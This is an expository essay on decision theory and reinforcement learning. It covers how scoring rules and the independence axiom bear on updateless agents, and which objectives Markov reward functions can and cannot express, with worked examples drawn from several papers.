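An agent can settle every question about policies and observations and still need a rule for scoring prospects. In counterfactual mugging, an agent is asked for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and she receives $x if it lands heads, provided she would have paid after tails. For an updateless agent, the policy of paying offers an even chance of gaining $x or losing $100. The smallest x that makes this policy worth adopting depends on how she scores that prospect.

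| Scoring rule | Condition for paying | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | (x − 100)/2 > 0 | $100 |
| Expected logarithm of final wealth, starting from $1,000 | (1,000 + x) × 900 > 1,000² | about $111 |
| Risk function r(p) = p², utility equal to dollars | −100 + (x + 100)/4 > 0 | $300 |

At the threshold, paying and refusing tie. If the reward is $200, the first two agents pay and the third refuses. Someone who watches the third agent refuse might conclude that she conditioned on tails, but she evaluated the policy in advance and found it too risky. Raising the reward to $10,000 would distinguish the two explanations, because she would then pay, while an agent who conditions on tails would still refuse.

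In Newcomb's problem the scoring rule matters much less. Under intervention, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more whatever box B contains, so it scores higher under every risk function. Under conditioning, taking one box scores 1,000,000 × r(0.99) and taking both scores 1,000 + 1,000,000 × r(0.01). With r(p) = p², these are 980,100 and 1,100. Taking both boxes scores higher only if r(0.99) exceeds r(0.01) by less than 0.001, which requires the risk function to be almost flat between those probabilities, as it is for an agent who considers only the worst outcome.

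### Copies, updating and independence

Two months before proposing updateless decision theory, Wei Dai argued that independence also fails when an agent doesn't know which of several copies she is. In his example, someone copies a sleeping person, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives the person who presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Each wants at least one of the two to be immune.

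Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If both copies press A, or both press B, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them is immune. If both press C, they get different vaccines, so at least one is certain to be immune. But to each copy, C looks like an even chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B, and by the independence axiom that can't be better than both getting A for certain and getting B for certain.

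Both halves of this "lottery" happen in the same world, and how useful one vaccine is depends on where the other went. Dai considers attaching utility to what happens to both copies instead. Expected utility then ranks C first, but the probability of being the original is no longer used. The example therefore counts against attaching utility to what happens to "me", but it doesn't refute independence for complete descriptions of the world.

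In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalls that Vladimir Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and that the discussion helped produce updateless decision theory. Dai's first statement of the theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, but only as a placeholder. Dai thinks the question of what should replace it is still open.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant goes further and calls expected utility maximisation a mistake. Every argument for it that Garrabrant knows assumes that once an agent has observed something, she stops caring about the worlds where the observation turned out differently. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, so those arguments give her no reason to accept independence.

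Garrabrant illustrates the idea with a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like best. Suppose the couple chooses the policy with the highest product of their expected utilities, a rule that favours compromise.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 |
| Boston | 3 | 5 |
| California | 3 | 10 |

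If California were impossible, they would choose Boston, since 3 × 5 is more than 5 × 2. With the job still possible, "California, or else Atlanta" scores 3.4 × 8.4 = 28.56 and "California, or else Boston" scores 3 × 9 = 27. They therefore plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob already does well in the other 80% of cases. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates independence. If the job falls through, they decline to pay to switch to Boston, so no one can use them as a money pump.

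A critic can restore expected utility by counting "Atlanta after Bob missed the job" as a separate outcome with a higher value, as Broome would. The couple's case also depends on caring about fairness between branches, which an updateless agent need not do. An updateless agent who scores policies by expected money satisfies independence. Garrabrant's point removes an argument for independence, but anyone who wants to reject the axiom still needs a preference that seems worth keeping, like the couple's or the parent's.

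## Which strategies some utility function can make optimal

Someone who already knows which strategies an agent should follow can look for a utility function that makes them optimal. One always exists if any utility function is allowed and ties count as optimal, but there may be none if the function must take a particular form and the desired strategies must have higher expected utility than all the others.

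Researchers have mostly studied this question in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which has

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- a probability for each next state, given the current state and action;
- a starting state;
- a reward r(s, a), which is a number for each state and action;
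- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

The agent maximises the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ × r(s₁, a₁) + γ² × r(s₂, a₂) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Under a *stationary* policy, the agent chooses its action based only on the current state, though it may randomise.

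Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004) holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal captures all that we mean by goals and purposes. There are three ways to test it. The easiest test is whether some reward makes a given policy optimal. A harder one is whether some reward makes every policy in a given set optimal and no others, and the hardest is whether some reward reproduces a whole ranking of policies.

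### Allowed actions in each state

Suppose a policy counts as optimal only if it does as well as possible from every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a set of stationary policies is then the optimal set of some Markov reward exactly when

1. each state has a fixed list of one or more allowed actions, and
2. the set consists of all the policies that use only allowed actions.

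A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for forbidden ones makes such a set optimal. Every policy in the set has value 0 from every state. A policy outside the set sometimes takes a forbidden action in some state, so its value from that state is negative.

For the other direction, take any Markov reward and let V*(s) be the highest value the agent can get from state s. As *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes, some deterministic stationary policy achieves this value from all states at once. The best the agent can do after starting with action a is

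Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)

We call an action allowed in state s if no other action there has a higher Q*. A policy that sometimes takes any other action in s gets less than V*(s) from that state, because Q* includes the value of the best possible continuation. A policy that takes only allowed actions loses nothing at any step, so it gets V* in every state. The optimal policies are therefore exactly those that take only allowed actions.

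A Markov reward can therefore make any deterministic stationary policy the only optimal one, since the modeller can allow just the action that policy takes in each state. But no Markov reward can make only the "always go the same way" policies optimal on a grid. For "always north", "always east" and the other two to be optimal, every square must allow all four directions, and then changing direction along the way is optimal too. Similarly, a reward that makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" optimal must allow all three moves, so "always rock" is also optimal, as the linearity of expected utility already implied.

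### Two worlds with two states

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues judge policies only by their value from the starting state. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they give a task that no Markov reward can express.

In their first example, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. The agent starts on the left, and action 2 keeps it there, so the policy "always take action 2" produces the same behaviour and has the same value from the starting state. This problem disappears if the modeller judges policies from every state, as in Skalse and Abate's condition.

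The second example is harder to dismiss. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whichever action it takes. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the left state, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the right state. Each policy's value is the amount below, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²).

| | Action 1 on the right | Action 2 on the right |
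|---|---|---|
| Action 1 on the left | x₁ + γy₁ | **x₁ + γy₂** |
| Action 2 on the left | **x₂ + γy₁** | x₂ + γy₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies, in bold, add up to the same total as the values of the other two, so they can't both be better than both of the others, whatever the rewards. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't make this possible.

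Letting acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one, sometimes helps. Suppose every policy is acceptable except "always take action 2". Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie also makes the fourth tie with them, but if the three can differ, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 is enough. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies are then worth 10, about 5.3 and about 4.7, and the unacceptable one is worth 0.

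### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards:

V(π) = Σ r(s, a) × m(s, a)

where m(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. For a set of acceptable policies that must tie, the algorithm

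1. lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state;
2. calculates m for the acceptable policies and the fringe;
3. uses linear programming to look for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat the fringe by as much as possible;
4. returns those rewards if the margin is positive, and otherwise reports that none exist.

Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can improve any suboptimal policy one state at a time until it is optimal. A path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable optimum must include a fringe policy, so if the acceptable policies beat every fringe policy, they beat all the others too. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies. Two acceptable policies have at most 16 fringe policies in total, so the algorithm can ignore most of the other 79.

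The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but only if rewards can take any value. Deciding whether rewards of 0 and 1 can produce a given partial ranking is NP-hard.

The algorithm can also search for one reward that works in several environments. Abel and colleagues show that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. In their example, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 switches states in one environment, and the effects are reversed in the other. The required policy ends up in a different state in each environment, so no reward for states works in both, but a reward for the required actions would, by the construction in Skalse and Abate's proof.

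To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states, three actions and two acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible when acceptable policies could differ in value. Fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies were less alike, which Skalse and Abate's condition explains. If two optimal policies disagree in several states, every combination of their actions is also optimal. With four states and three actions, 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs of policies differ in a single state, so when every policy visits every state, only 10% of pairs can be exactly the optimal set.

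In another experiment, a learning program moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a reward designed by an algorithm quickly led the program to one of these policies, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. So the designed reward works, but its speed is unsurprising because the algorithm was given the acceptable policies in advance.

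### Several objectives, risk and missed possibilities

Skalse and Abate mostly require the reward to rank policies correctly. They argue that a program rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect policies the program might find.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that has several rewards and ranks policies by some rule based on each reward's expected total. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Suppose the parent with one car and two children ranks policies by the lower of the children's chances of getting the car. Giving the car to either child outright scores 0 and a fair coin toss scores ½, so she prefers the toss. Under a weighted sum, as under expected utility, the toss can't beat both outright gifts.

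With a few degenerate exceptions, the theorem also implies that no single reward can reproduce the ranking of policies that comes from giving one reward absolute priority over another, counting how many rewards reach a target, or maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another. But a reward can sometimes select the right policy without reproducing the whole ranking. In a finite problem, putting a large enough weight on the higher-priority reward makes the same deterministic policies optimal as absolute priority would.

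The second theorem is about risk. Skalse and Abate ask whether a second Markov reward could make an agent cautious by making its total equal to a curved function of its original total, such as the square root. Suppose first that each step either earns 1 or earns 0, and the total is G. If a new reward pays x for the first kind of step and y for the second, the new total is

y/(1 − γ) + (x − y) × G

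This is a straight line in G, so no choice of x and y can produce a square root. The theorem extends this to any number of different rewards, provided γ is at least 0.5. Then, for any given step, some sequence of the best and worst steps has the same total as repeating that step forever. A new reward that ranks all sequences as the old one did must preserve these ties, so every step's new reward lies on the same straight line.

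The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment. If each history leads to its own final state, the modeller can attach any utility to that state, curved or not. Skalse and Abate answer that doing so requires detailed knowledge of the environment and produces a reward that won't work in other environments.

Their third theorem covers *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task, for instance by penalising entry to every room with no way back. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward expresses it in all environments. In this example, the rooms to penalise vary because different buildings have different one-way doors. This limit matters for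 a program that must act in unfamiliar places, but much less for someone writing down one decision problem whose possibilities they already know.

### Letting utility depend on history

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. They dismiss the example with the unreachable state because its two policies produce identical histories, so preferences over histories give no basis for choosing between them.

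For the other example, they allow utility to depend on the whole history. If the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility u for each history, and the modeller can define the reward for a step t after history h as

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. In the alternating world, the modeller can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. On the grid, a reward of 1 for repeating the last move makes "always go the same way" optimal without also rewarding wandering. A cautious agent's utility can be the square root of its total so far. Gaining 5 then gives a reward of about 2.2 if the agent had nothing before, and 1 if it already had 4.

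A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same step t comes before each of two histories A and B. The axiom requires the agent's preference between the longer histories to be γ(t) times as strong as its preference between A and B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. Setting B to the empty history, with utility 0, and calling the utility of the single step r(t) gives

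u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when some Markov reward with step-dependent discounting represents them. In the alternating world, the agent wants action 2 on the right after action 1 on the left, and action 1 on the right after action 2 on the left. An earlier step therefore reverses its preference, but multiplying by γ(t) can never do that.

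Adding history to the state fixes violations of the fifth axiom, but not violations of independence. Suppose a firm maximises earnings while keeping expected damage at or below 1.

| Project | Earnings | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a fair toss between B and C to one between A and C, because the first earns 5 on average and just meets the limit, while the second earns 0.5. Its best policy is a fair toss between A and B, which earns 5.5 on average. No utility function over histories can make that toss better than both A and B. Rock, paper and scissors remains impossible for the same reason.

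In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1, and scores its policy by the average total minus a multiple of the variance. If that multiple is greater than 2, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. It can only do this if its policy can depend on the first amount. Once the state records that amount, a Markov reward can make this policy optimal, but it still can't reproduce the whole ranking. With a penalty of three times the variance, a certain total of 0 scores 0 and a certain total of 2 scores 2, but a fair coin toss between them scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than either, whereas the expected reward of the toss must lie between theirs.

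Letting utility depend on the whole history also makes the reward hypothesis much less informative. Any deterministic policy, however pointless, is optimal if we assign utility 1 to every history that fits it and 0 to every other. The same problem arises when outcomes can be redescribed to excuse any choice. Learning also becomes harder, because even two possible observations and two possible actions per step give more than a million ten-step histories.

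### Using several rewards with minimum levels

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) keeps rewards Markov but uses several at once, and accepts a policy if its expected total for each reward reaches the minimum set for that reward. In the alternating world with γ = 0.9, suppose action 2 gives 1 in the first reward and −1 in the second, and action 1 gives 0 in both. The minimum totals are 2 for the first reward and −8 for the second.

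| Policy | First total | Second total | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Action 1 on the left, 2 on the right | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
| Action 2 on the left, 1 on the right | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| Always action 2 | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same expected discounted visits m(s, a) as an unacceptable one. The method needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. For randomised policies, the condition is that no unacceptable policy's visits equal a weighted average of acceptable policies' visits.

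The method has two drawbacks. In the worst case, the modeller has to write a separate reward to exclude each bad policy, which is little better than listing the bad policies. The minimum levels may also allow policies the modeller didn't consider. For example, tossing a coin at every step gives totals of 5 and −5 here, so it also meets the minimum levels.

### Comparing ways to state an objective

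In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 methods of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first method can express every ranking of stationary policies that the second can. Five of the methods can each express a ranking that the other four can't.

| Method | Something it can reward | A limitation |
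|---|---|---|
| Reward machine: Markov rewards plus a finite memory | Repeating the last move | A tiny change in policy can't cause a jump in value |
| Linear temporal logic: the probability that a formula is true of the whole history | Pressing a button eventually | It can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Long-run average reward | Good performance in the long run | It ignores differences confined to the early steps |
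| Regularised reward: reward minus a penalty on the action probabilities | Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often | It has no memory of earlier steps |
| A function of the expected total reward | Succeeding at least half the time, with no credit for more | It uses only one expected total |

The button example shows why jumps matter. An agent that never presses the button scores 0 in temporal logic, while an agent that presses it with probability 0.001 at each step scores 1, because it is certain to press it eventually. With a discounted reward of 1 for the first press and γ = 0.9, the second agent scores only about 0.01. For rock, paper, scissors, the penalty could be the sum of the squared probabilities of the three moves, which is 1 for always playing rock and ⅓ for playing each move equally often.

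More general methods can express more, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimise in general. Even assigning an arbitrary number to every policy can't express some rankings that give one reward absolute priority over another. Some of the equivalences they prove are less useful than they sound. For example, an arbitrary function of one discounted total can express any utility over histories, but only because the modeller can choose rewards that give every history a different total, so that the total identifies the history.

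In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is a preference between policies. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. Abel and Ho expect there to be other ways of connecting rewards to preferences, and cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

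*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing reward functions with goals, constraints and a model of the world, partly because maximising reward restricts the possible solutions. How much this adds depends on the constraints. In a finite problem, an ordinary utility function can enforce a rule that must hold in every history by penalising violations heavily enough, provided some policy can satisfy the rule. But a limit on an *average*, like the firm's limit on expected damage, can make a randomised policy the only optimal one, which no utility function over histories can do.
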